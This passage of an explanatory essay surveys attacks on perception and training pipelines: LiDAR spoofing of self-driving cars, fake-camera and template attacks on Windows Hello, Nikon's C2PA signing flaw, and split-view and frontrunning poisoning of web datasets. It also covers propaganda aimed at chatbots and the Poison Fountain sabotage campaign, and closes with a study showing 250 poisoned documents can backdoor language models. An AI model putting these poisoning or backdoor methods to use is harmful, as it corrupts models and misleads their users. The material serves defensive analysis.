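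The researchers tested each patch on the second half of the same short drive they had used to design it. The results apply to an attacker who prepares for a particular junction or follows a particular vehicle, and are weaker evidence about a patch that has to work anywhere. In a partly physical test, the team printed the road sheet, photographed three people standing near it, and inserted the photographs into 30 frames of an existing recording, keeping the original LiDAR data. The model's average confidence in the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. Reusing the LiDAR data seems reasonable because a flat sheet should barely alter a scan, but the team did not test the sheet with a car driving towards it.

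### Newer LiDARs and moving targets

Most research on LiDAR attacks, including the physical test by Hallyburton and colleagues, used one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine LiDARs. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 false points into the VLP-16, compared with about 200 in earlier work. But the VLP-16 was the only one of the nine in which they could arrange the false points into a shape of their choice.

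To place a false point, an attacker has to send a pulse at the right moment. An error of 100 nanoseconds moves the point by 15 metres. Many newer LiDARs fire at slightly random intervals, so the attacker cannot predict when the next measurement will begin. Others give their pulses a pattern, called a fingerprint, and reject reflections without it. These features help prevent interference between nearby LiDARs, but they also provide some security. They should make the attack with points behind a real car much harder, since that attack depends on controlling distance. But Sato and colleagues found that the features may protect less than earlier researchers had expected.

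Hiding an object from a LiDAR is easier than making it detect a fake one. Sato and colleagues fired laser pulses at a much higher rate than the LiDAR's own, without trying to match its timing. The LiDAR then receives false pulses almost whenever it is ready to detect a reflection, and calculates random distances. This scatters the points on a real car, so the detector no longer finds it. The attack removed more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 × 10 metres, enough to hide five cars, and it also worked on newer LiDARs. However, these tests used detectors that rely on LiDAR alone. In a car with late fusion, the camera model could still detect the hidden vehicle.

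Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem of aiming in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Their equipment finds and tracks the victim's LiDAR, points the laser automatically and then fires. They demonstrated attacks on a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. A refined removal attack, which uses some knowledge of when the LiDAR scans each direction, also worked against sensors with fingerprinting.

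Their removal test on a vehicle running Autoware was more modest. It was done at 5 km/h on a private road at night, with an older-generation sensor, the VLP-32c. The work shows that it is possible to aim at a fast car, but a slow test with an older sensor is weak evidence about what would happen to a modern robotaxi in traffic.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that existing mitigations against high-frequency pulse attacks on LiDAR do not prevent serious failures, such as missing a pedestrian. Once the attack has turned the point cloud into near-random noise, software that receives only the points has almost nothing to recover the scene from. The paper therefore proposes working from the full signal that the sensor receives. Checks against other sensors can still help with a different task, detecting attacks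 on LiDAR positioning. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) does this with inertial sensors.

### Signs that a car remembers

Commercial cars may also be harder to deceive because they do not judge each picture separately. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and other researchers tested published attacks on the sign recognition in commercial cars. Some attacks worked reliably against particular functions, but overall they succeeded much less often than earlier research on academic models had suggested.

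A likely reason is that many commercial systems, once they have recognised a sign, keep it in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign therefore has to prevent the system from recognising it during the whole approach. Suppose the software examines the sign in 20 frames and the attack has a 95% chance of working in each. If the frames were independent, the sign would stay hidden in all 20 with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, whereas an academic test that counted single frames would measure a success rate of 95%.

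The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to recognise a sign that is not there, since fooling the car briefly may be enough for it to store the sign. A developer could require several consistent frames before storing a sign, but genuine signs would then take longer to register.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Manufacturers disagree about whether a car needs LiDAR. Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu combine it with cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that LiDAR and radar make driving less safe because the software has to choose which sensor to rely on when their readings conflict. Supporters of combining sensors reply that each type compensates for the others' weaknesses. A camera does not measure distance directly, LiDAR does not detect colour, and darkness affects a camera far more than LiDAR, which supplies its own light.

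For ordinary driving, the published comparisons favour using several sensors. Cheng and colleagues list standard accuracy scores for five fusion models, which ranged from 0.654 to 0.699 with camera and LiDAR together and from 0.576 to 0.692 with LiDAR alone. Three of the models were also scored with the camera alone, and ranged from 0.227 to 0.362. That comparison is unfair to camera-only designs, because these networks were built for fusion. BEVFormer, which was designed for cameras, did better but still had the lowest precision in the road-sheet test before any attack. All of these are research models from around 2022, so their results do not establish how well a manufacturer's current system performs.

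Adding a LiDAR helped little against the patch on a vehicle, which reduced BEVFormer's confidence by 90% and that of the fusion models by 69–89%. The two BEVFusion models detected pedestrians with an average precision of about 0.99 without the sheet on the road, but with it they scored 0.337 and 0.242, compared with 0.605 for BEVFormer. A model that is much better at detecting pedestrians under normal conditions can therefore be worse under attack. Adding a LiDAR also exposes a car to attacks on LiDARs.

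Musk's question about which sensor to believe is difficult. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about software that raises an alarm when camera and LiDAR disagree, since the car still has to act on one of them. I think the answer depends on which mistake would do more harm. If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to deceive both to cause a collision, but can force an emergency stop by deceiving one. If the car brakes only when both agree, false alarms become rarer, but an attacker can hide an obstacle by deceiving just one sensor. The first rule seems clearly better at low speed in a city, but on a motorway an unnecessary emergency stop can itself cause a rear-end collision.

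These rules require separate detections from each sensor, which late fusion provides but early fusion usually does not. A third sensor, such as radar, could also help settle disagreements. Radar measures distance, so it might expose false LiDAR points behind a real car, which a single camera cannot do. It is less certain to help with the altered traffic cone. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar but did not test it, and they warn that an object's shape may affect radar readings too.

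## Protecting the path from sensor to model: face login and signing cameras

Adding a third sensor to a car doesn't help if an attacker can reach the wiring behind all three and send the computer made-up readings. The attacks with the altered traffic cone, the printed sheet on the road and the false laser pulses didn't involve the wiring. They gave the sensors something physical to record, and the sensors recorded it correctly. Specialists in biometrics, the recognition of people by features such as faces and fingerprints, call this a *presentation attack*, in which the attacker puts something false, such as a mask or a photograph, in front of a genuine sensor. In an *injection attack*, the attacker bypasses the sensor and sends the model data that no trusted sensor captured.

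An extra sensor can expose a mask, for example by measuring depth or heat, but it gives no protection if the attacker supplies its readings too. Authenticated capture stops injected data, because the receiver checks that the data came from a particular sensor and has not changed on the way. It does not detect a mask, because a genuine sensor recorded the image.

### Why an ordinary photograph fails in infrared

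Windows Hello, which Microsoft launched in 2015, lets people log in to a computer with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. For face login, Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication* specifies a camera that records near-infrared light, which is just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. Phone screens emit hardly any near-infrared light, so a face on a screen looks dark to the camera. Many coloured inks also barely show up in infrared. Even if an attacker prints a picture from social media in an ink that does show up, the shades will be wrong because faces look different in infrared and in colour.

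None of this rules out a photograph taken in infrared. In 2017 Matthias Deeg and Philipp Buchegger of the German security firm SySS fooled the system with a specially printed, low-resolution infrared photograph of the user. According to SecurityWeek, some of their attacks succeeded even with Microsoft's "enhanced anti-spoofing" feature turned on. In *Biometricks*, SySS advised users to turn the feature on and then set up face login again. A computer upgraded from a vulnerable version of Windows stayed vulnerable until its owner did so, presumably because the upgrade kept the old face data. The infrared sensor made the attack harder, since infrared portraits are much rarer than ordinary ones, but a good infrared print could still pass for a face.

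### A substitute camera

Tsarfati (2021), in *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery*, bypassed the camera. Working at the security firm CyberArk, he built a USB device that identified itself to the computer as a compatible camera and unlocked it by sending stored infrared images of the user. The device also sent colour images, as a real camera would, but these showed the cartoon character SpongeBob. Windows evidently relied on the infrared images alone, and one genuine infrared image of the user's face was enough.

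The weakness comes from USB. A newly connected device sends the computer a description that includes its maker and model, and the USB standard gives the computer no way to verify it. A keyboard can send a false description just as easily, but its user still has to know the password, whereas a face is visible to anyone who passes.

The attacker needs the victim's computer, custom hardware and an infrared image of the victim. Tsarfati suggested that a camera in a lift could capture the image. He also believed that an attacker could convert an ordinary colour photograph into an infrared image, but had not tested this enough to be sure. CyberArk had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. It is a plausible threat to a journalist or a senior engineer whose laptop is worth stealing, but is unlikely to affect most other people.

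Comparing the colour and infrared images would have exposed the SpongeBob image, but not a device that sent a matching pair. Both sensors share one cable, so whoever replaces the camera controls both readings. Windows later began to require the colour camera as well, according to a Windows Central report quoted in the forum thread *Windows Hello face unlock no longer works in the dark*. Microsoft's stated reason was a spoofing vulnerability, and the drawback is that face login no longer works in the dark. One forum user claims that turning the colour camera off makes infrared login work again. If that unconfirmed claim is right, an attacker could perhaps avoid the second check in the same way.

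### Microsoft's list of trusted cameras

Microsoft released a fix in July 2021. According to Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021), the fix made Windows accept face images only from trusted cameras. Windows automatically trusted the camera a new user enrolled with and asked existing users to confirm once with their PIN. Administrators could also block all external cameras from face login.

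In August 2021, Tsarfati wrote that the attack still seemed possible if the attacker copied an external camera that the computer already trusted. The list of trusted cameras relies on identifying information that a USB device supplies about itself. Blocking external cameras avoids the problem, but people who work with the laptop closed and a camera on the monitor then can't use that camera for face login.

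Microsoft's more thorough answer was Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS), which protects the path from the camera to the face-matching software. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* describes how a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath Windows, reserves areas of memory that ordinary programs cannot open. The camera writes its images there, and the matching software runs in the same isolated environment. ESS encrypts the stored face data with keys available only inside that environment. It requires a compatible camera, chipset and firmware, so an owner cannot add it to a laptop that lacks them.

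For fingerprint readers, ESS instead uses a certificate that the manufacturer builds into each compatible reader. Windows checks the certificate before opening a secure session. Without this session, an attacker could record a genuine "match" message and send it again later. Computers commonly prevent this by sending a new random number each time and accepting only a reply that incorporates it.

ESS supports external fingerprint readers because they can prove their identity in this way. It did not support external face cameras, and Microsoft has not explained why, according to Windows Central's *Windows Hello vs Enhanced Sign-in Security*. Someone who wants to log in with an external camera can turn ESS off in the settings, but then loses its protection. Microsoft turns ESS on by default on Copilot+ PCs, its category of computers with AI hardware.

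### Replacing the stored face

Later researchers changed the stored face data that Windows compares with camera images, rather than attacking the camera. *Windows Hello for Business* (2025) reports this work, which the German security firm ERNW did for the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Without ESS, Windows encrypts the database of enrolled faces, but everything needed to decrypt it is on the same computer. An attacker with administrator rights can therefore decrypt and alter it. ERNW swapped the account identifiers of two enrolled users, and each person's face then opened the other's account.

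At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, one researcher enrolled his face on a separate laptop, extracted the resulting template and planted it on the target computer, according to TechSpot. Authenticating the camera would not have prevented this, because the attack used a genuine camera and a real face.

An administrator already controls the computer, so the attack matters mainly in companies, where a local administrator could use it to log in as a colleague with wider network access. ERNW did not expect Microsoft to fix the flaw, partly because ESS was already available as a mitigation. ap Verlag's *Projekt »Windows seziert«* reports that the BSI recommends turning on ESS and enrolling only one person per device.

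The BSI published the full 170-page analysis in July 2026, according to ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business Full Report Has Been Released* (2026). The analysis also covers presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *BSI analysis exposes limits of Windows Hello biometrics* describes two tests on a version of Windows 10 for businesses. In one, the researchers enrolled a mask instead of a face and then logged in with a second mask of the same person. In the other, one person enrolled wearing a scarf, glasses and a hood, and another person wearing the same things could log in.

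Both tests showed that the software failed to reject a mask. But because both began with an unusual enrolment, they are weak evidence that a mask would match a user who had enrolled with a bare face. A company can reduce the danger by supervising enrolment. ESS seems unlikely to help much, because it protects an image only after the camera has taken it.

### Injected video in remote identity checks

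Banks and other companies often check new customers remotely. The applicant films their face with their own phone, and software compares the video with an identity document. An attacker who applies this way already owns the capture device, so they don't need to steal one. They can feed the software a prepared video through a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera. They can do the same with an emulator, which imitates a phone on an ordinary computer.

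ID Tech's *New Standard Introduced for Assessing Biometric Injection Attacks* says that many vendors of identity checks have reported a rise in injection attacks. This is weak evidence of how common the attacks are, because the vendors have a product to sell and can count only the attacks they detect. ID.me's count of 80,000 attempts in 2020 doesn't help either, because it combines masks and deepfakes. But a rise is plausible, because a forger can send the same file to many companies without making a mask or worrying about the lighting.

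Testers had an international standard for presentation attacks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, but no equivalent for injection attacks. In November 2024, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published a technical specification on them. CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), defines the attacks and gives guidance on detecting them, reducing the risk and writing a test plan. About eight weeks earlier, the French standards body AFNOR had proposed an international standard on the same subject, in ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024).

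The European specification does not cover the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the tamper-resistant chips that hold keys. A product can therefore get a good result by catching the injected videos the testers tried, even if it cannot establish which camera a video came from. That result may not hold against a better attack, just as an image classifier's robust accuracy may fall under one.

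### What a signed photograph proves

Establishing which camera a picture came from is the purpose of cameras that sign photographs. Many of them follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. In simplified form, signing has three parts:

1. **Hash.** The camera computes a short fingerprint of the image, h = H(image). Changing even one pixel produces a different hash.
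2. **Signature.** The camera combines the hash with a secret number, its private key, to produce a signature, s = Sign(private key, h). Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but cannot use the public key to make a new one.
3. **Certificate.** An authority that the checker trusts signs a statement linking the public key to the camera or its maker.

To check a photograph, software recomputes the hash, tests the signature against it and looks up the certificate. A matching hash shows that the image has not changed since the camera signed it, but only if the signature is valid, because a forger could alter the image and compute a new hash. A valid signature shows that the signer had the private key, and the certificate shows whose key it was.

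Certificates also let an authority withdraw its trust. heise online's *Photo news* compares them with the certificates behind a web browser's lock symbol, which website owners have to renew regularly and an authority can revoke.

### The pug in the cockpit

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera with firmware version 2.00. On 3 September 2025, Nikon Rumors published *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III*, in which a reader, Adam Horshack, reported that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken.

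The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which blends a new photograph with an earlier one from the memory card. The mode accepted any valid raw file from a Z6III, including one from another camera that had no signing certificate. The camera then signed the combined picture as its own. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes Horshack's first demonstration, in which he photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" with one Z6III, moved the memory card to a second, and got a signed copy.

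That picture had been taken through a lens. Horshack then wrote software that converted any digital image to Nikon's raw format, and used it on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the camera signed this picture too.

Horshack got a Nikon camera's firmware to sign data that did not come from the camera's own sensor, without breaking the cryptography. The hash matched the image, the signature was valid, and the certificate belonged to a Nikon camera. The memory card gave an attacker the same kind of opening as the USB port in Tsarfati's attack. Nikon could close this opening by making the camera refuse to sign a multiple exposure unless it can verify its own signature on the earlier picture.

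Nikon suspended the service on 5 September without saying what was wrong, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Photographers could no longer install new certificates, but the suspension did not affect those already on cameras. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reports that Nikon then announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* adds that Nikon promised a fix.

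Revoking all the certificates casts doubt on the genuine photographs as well as the fake pug picture. If a signing key is stolen, a reliable record of when each picture was signed can preserve trust in the pictures signed before the theft. Such a record would not have helped Nikon's customers if, as seems likely, the flaw had been there since the signing function first appeared.

Revocation also works only if each service that checks photographs finds out that a certificate is no longer valid. According to heise online, some sites went on accepting the false images.

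### The scene in front of the lens

Even with the flaw fixed, a forger could display an AI-generated picture on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera. The signature would be valid, but it would show only which device produced the data and that the data had not changed since, not that the scene was genuine. Windows Hello has the same limit, since ESS can deliver an image of a mask to the matching software unaltered.

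A camera could measure depth and sign the measurement together with the photograph, which would reveal whether someone had photographed a flat screen. The depth measurement would not show that a scene was staged with actors, so a newspaper that receives a signed photograph still has to compare it with other pictures or find a witness.

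## Keeping web-scale training data as it was reviewed

A signing camera can show that a photograph has not changed since the camera took it. Developers who collect training data from the web usually have no such signature to check, and their data may change between review and training. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways for an attacker to exploit this delay.

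Many image datasets are only lists of links. LAION-5B, for example, consists of about five billion web addresses with a caption for each. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and publishing copies could raise copyright and privacy problems, so each user downloads them from the original websites. Other datasets are snapshots, which the publisher copies from a website and distributes whole. Wikipedia releases a snapshot of its articles twice a month.

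### Buying the address of a picture

The holder of a domain name pays a regular fee, and if the payments stop, anyone else can register the name. Suppose a dataset links to a picture on a gardening site, with the caption "apple from our orchard". The gardener gives up the site, and an attacker buys the name and puts a different picture at the same address. Everyone who later downloads the dataset gets the attacker's picture with the gardener's caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's users see different data from what its reviewer saw.

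The attacker cannot change the captions, because they are part of the published list, but can buy domains hosting images whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images per target in a private copy of the LAION-400M dataset, and a model trained on that copy gave the false label for six of ten target pictures.

They examined ten datasets. They counted a domain as expired if four lookups, made from two places in May and August 2022, all returned no record of it. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a registrar was offering it for sale.

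| Dataset | Released | Images, in millions | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Hash of each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | Added after the study |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | Added after the study |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | Added after the study |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | Perceptual hash only |
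| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | Added after the study |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | Added after the study |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | Added after the study |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | No |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | Yes, but rarely checked |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | Yes, but rarely checked |

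Older datasets contain more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. Collecting the links for COYO-700M took nearly a year, and some domains expired in that time. On the day the dataset came out, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60.

An attack of this kind affects only people who download the images after the domain changes owners. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one computer fetched at least 90% of the links they controlled, and found more than 800. CC-3M, by then four years old, still had at least 29 downloads a month.

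The researchers' servers answered every request for an image with a "not found" error, which makes the usual download programs skip the image, so the study did not poison anyone's data. Each site's front page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner.

They also looked for real attacks by searching for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found one such domain in CC-3M, owned by a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every picture. They found none in LAION-400M, but they checked only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with at least one changed picture, so they could have missed an attack on a few small sites.

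### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Volunteers remove most vandalism from Wikipedia quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time will seldom be in a snapshot. An attacker does better by predicting when the copying program will reach a particular article. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English edition, the program started on the 1st and 20th of each month, went through the articles in order of their ID numbers and took nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published its progress live. The program's pace hardly varied, so an attacker could estimate the time for each article as

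copying time ≈ start of this snapshot + (previous copying time − start of previous snapshot)

If the program reached an article nine hours after starting last time, it will probably take about as long again. The attacker edits the article shortly before then. Volunteers may soon correct the live page, but the snapshot keeps the malicious version. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

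Predictions of when a Wikipedia article would be copied were usually right to within about 30 minutes, with up to another 30 minutes of uncertainty about the previous copying time. An attacker would therefore have to edit as much as an hour early, and about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. Allowing for edits made too early or too late, an estimated 6.5% or more of malicious edits would enter the snapshot. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English edition, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable.

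Carlini and colleagues worked from the public record of past edits and reversions rather than making edits themselves, which they thought would be unethical. Their estimate assumes that Wikipedia wouldn't block someone who vandalised articles on a huge scale, though it surely would. But the estimate also assumes only one attempt per article, and an attacker interested in a few articles could try several times.

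### What a hash stops and what it discards

To prevent split-view poisoning, the publisher can add a cryptographic hash of each image to the list. The user's download program can then discard any file that doesn't match its hash, such as the attacker's picture on the former gardening site.

A hash check would also reject the gardener's own picture if the site had resized it. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original CC-3M images from 2018. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A user who enforced the hashes would lose two-thirds of the dataset, and most of the rejected images had probably changed for innocent reasons.

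A *perceptual hash*, which stays nearly the same after small visual changes, would reject fewer images than a hash of the exact file. The COYO-700M dataset includes one. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider it a real defence. Structured data allows a better compromise. *Same Data, Different Bytes* (2026) proposes an identifier meant to stay the same when two programs write the same number or text differently. This is harder with photographs, because recompressing one changes the picture as well as the file.

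Checking hashes discards much less usable data when the publisher stores the files. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) downloaded 37 collections of battery measurements and compared 5,935 files with the hashes that the hosts had published, and every file matched. Users still need a copy of the hashes from somewhere else, because an intruder on the host could replace both a file and its hash.

### Who adopted the hashes

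Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six datasets now include image hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

The hash check is optional, and LAION-400M's maintainers let each user decide whether to run it. According to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. The two older face datasets already had hashes, but of the six popular download programs the team examined for each dataset, only one could verify them. Three large datasets published after the first version of the paper, MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes.

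Reviewers for the security conference that accepted the paper objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them. The reviewers were right that these checks were well known, but the checks discard two-thirds of the data, a large enough loss to explain why publishers had not insisted on them.

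LAION (2024), the non-profit that publishes the LAION datasets, reports that it computed hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023 in response to the study. If an attacker had already replaced a picture by then, its hash would match the replacement rather than the original.

### Copying in random order, or a day late

Wikipedia could make frontrunning harder by copying its articles in random order. If a snapshot takes 24 hours and volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to revert a malicious edit, an edit that an attacker makes at the start has about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of being copied before it is reverted.

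This figure is no better than the 6.5% for the existing order, but the 6.5% is a cautious minimum for an attacker whose timing is off by up to an hour. With a fixed order, an attacker who could predict the copying time to the minute would succeed almost every time. Random order prevents such precise prediction, although an attacker with many accounts could keep restoring the edit.

Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day before releasing it and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that volunteers revert 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would reduce the surviving vandalism by a factor of five. The snapshot would be slightly older and take some extra work to produce. Only trusted moderators' corrections should be applied, because otherwise an attacker could use the delay to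 remove accurate text.

Both measures depend on somebody noticing the edit. They are less effective when an article has few readers, when a language has few moderators, or when a change looks reasonable to a person but affects a model. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

### Material that was harmful from the start

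In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION had failed to filter them out when it assembled the dataset. No attacker had swapped the images after review, so a hash check would not have flagged them.

After withdrawing the dataset, LAION also used the hashes to find abuse images. It compared the hashes with child-protection organisations' lists of known abuse images and removed 2,236 matching links, out of more than five billion, without opening any of the pictures. This method finds only files that some organisation has already identified, so it would miss a poisoned image made for a new attack.

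The problem is worse for Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly releases each hold around two billion pages. It has no reviewed original to compare with and no moderators to revert malicious edits. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users might accept an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to control many of them.

### Advice from the security agencies

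In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends all the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed. It also advises publishers of link datasets to download the linked items again from time to time and to remove or examine any that have changed.

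For data that an organisation already holds, the agencies recommend several further controls:

- **Provenance.** Record where each item came from and every later change, in a signed database that allows additions but no silent alterations.
- **Signatures.** Sign the original dataset, and have each person who revises it sign the new version.
- **Trusted storage.** Keep the data on certified encrypted devices, check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run if the check fails.

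These controls would help against an employee who secretly changes labels in a stored dataset, because the altered version would either lack a valid signature or carry one that identifies the signer. They do not show that the content was sound when it arrived. The agencies ask publishers to certify that their data contains no known malicious material, but call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor". If an organisation cannot check web-crawled data properly, the agencies advise against using it until there are better ways to establish trust.

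The agencies give no figures on how many organisations follow this advice. Some scientific archives already follow part of it. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) describes two systems for storing medical images, XNAT and OpenNeuro, that use hashes to detect damaged files. In the battery study, about 82% of the files had a published hash. But these archives use hashes largely to catch accidental damage, and their checks are not evidence that AI developers sign their training data or verify it before each run.

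### Propaganda in a public archive

People have tried to contaminate the web. The best-documented case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the Russian newspaper. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) puts its size at about 150 sites, which mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, argue that its purpose is to influence language models. They named this tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

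Such a network weakens the rule of accepting only claims that appear on many websites, because one operator can publish the same claim on all 150 sites. A developer would have to count independent owners, which is much harder than counting sites.

A false article changes a model's answers only if a crawler copies it, the developer's filters let it through, and the model learns enough from it to respond differently. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, has good evidence that crawlers copy such articles. DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all of them were in one monthly release, they would make up only about one page in 50,000, though the share would be far higher on subjects that few other sites cover.

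DFRLab could not test the later stages for Pravda because the model it used, Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B Base, has training data that ends in December 2023, before most of the articles existed. Its researchers predict that the material will skew future models.

The model did reproduce older propaganda. Given the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine, it continued the article almost word for word. This is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023, although Meta could have obtained it elsewhere. The test does not show that a chatbot built on the model would present the claim as true when asked about it.

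The same test failed with articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have learned from them without being able to recite them. DFRLab also found that many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, were empty in the archive. Their text appears only after a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's program does not do.

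### Learned in training or found by a search

Most of the alarming figures about Pravda, a Russian disinformation network, concern chatbots that search the web while answering. The monitoring company NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their responses. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes this to training data, but the article quotes a NewsGuard passage that refers to "retrieved data", meaning pages a chatbot looks up.

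A writer quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* posted an invented article ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, and chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite Schneier's title, the chatbots must have found the page through a live search, because developers do not collect data, train a model and release it in a day. An operator can fix that by blocking the site, as DFRLab notes, but blocking would not help with material learned in training.

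Other researchers dispute that grooming has had much effect. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims, submitting them from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The researchers attribute these cases to *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mainly poor ones. UTS (2025), which quotes the figures, also describes a quick test by an informed sceptic, in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's claims as false.

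The 33% and 5% figures may be compatible. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims that the Pravda network was known to have spread, as Lawfare explains, while Alyukov and colleagues used other questions and fewer chatbots. NewsGuard's choice of claims probably raised its figure. Neither group separated what the models had learned in training from what they found by searching, so the results cannot establish that Pravda has poisoned a model.

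### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, a group describing themselves as AI industry insiders launched Poison Fountain, a sabotage campaign that asked website owners to add links leading AI companies' crawlers to poisoned data. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, a summary of a report by The Register, traces the idea to Anthropic's research on how few malicious documents can degrade a model. The Register's source was anonymous and reportedly worked for a large US technology company. According to Red Hot Cyber, the organisers do not believe regulation can work and see sabotage as the only way to stop AI development.

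These reports describe the campaign's aims and methods, but no measured effect on any model. Checking hashes would not stop the campaign, because the material is poisoned before anyone collects it. A developer could block the campaign's own web addresses, but Red Hot Cyber reports that the organisers also encourage visitors to store the data and pass it on. Copies on other sites would get past the block, so the developer would have to recognise them by their content.

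## How many poisoned examples it takes, and training that tolerates a known number

A developer who checks hashes and blocks known bad sites will still train on some poisoned documents, so it matters how many a model can tolerate. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would control a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large collections fairly safe, because the attacker would have to write an enormous amount of text. But in October 2025, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents were enough to create one simple backdoor, however much clean text was in the training data.

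### The same 250 documents in models of four sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

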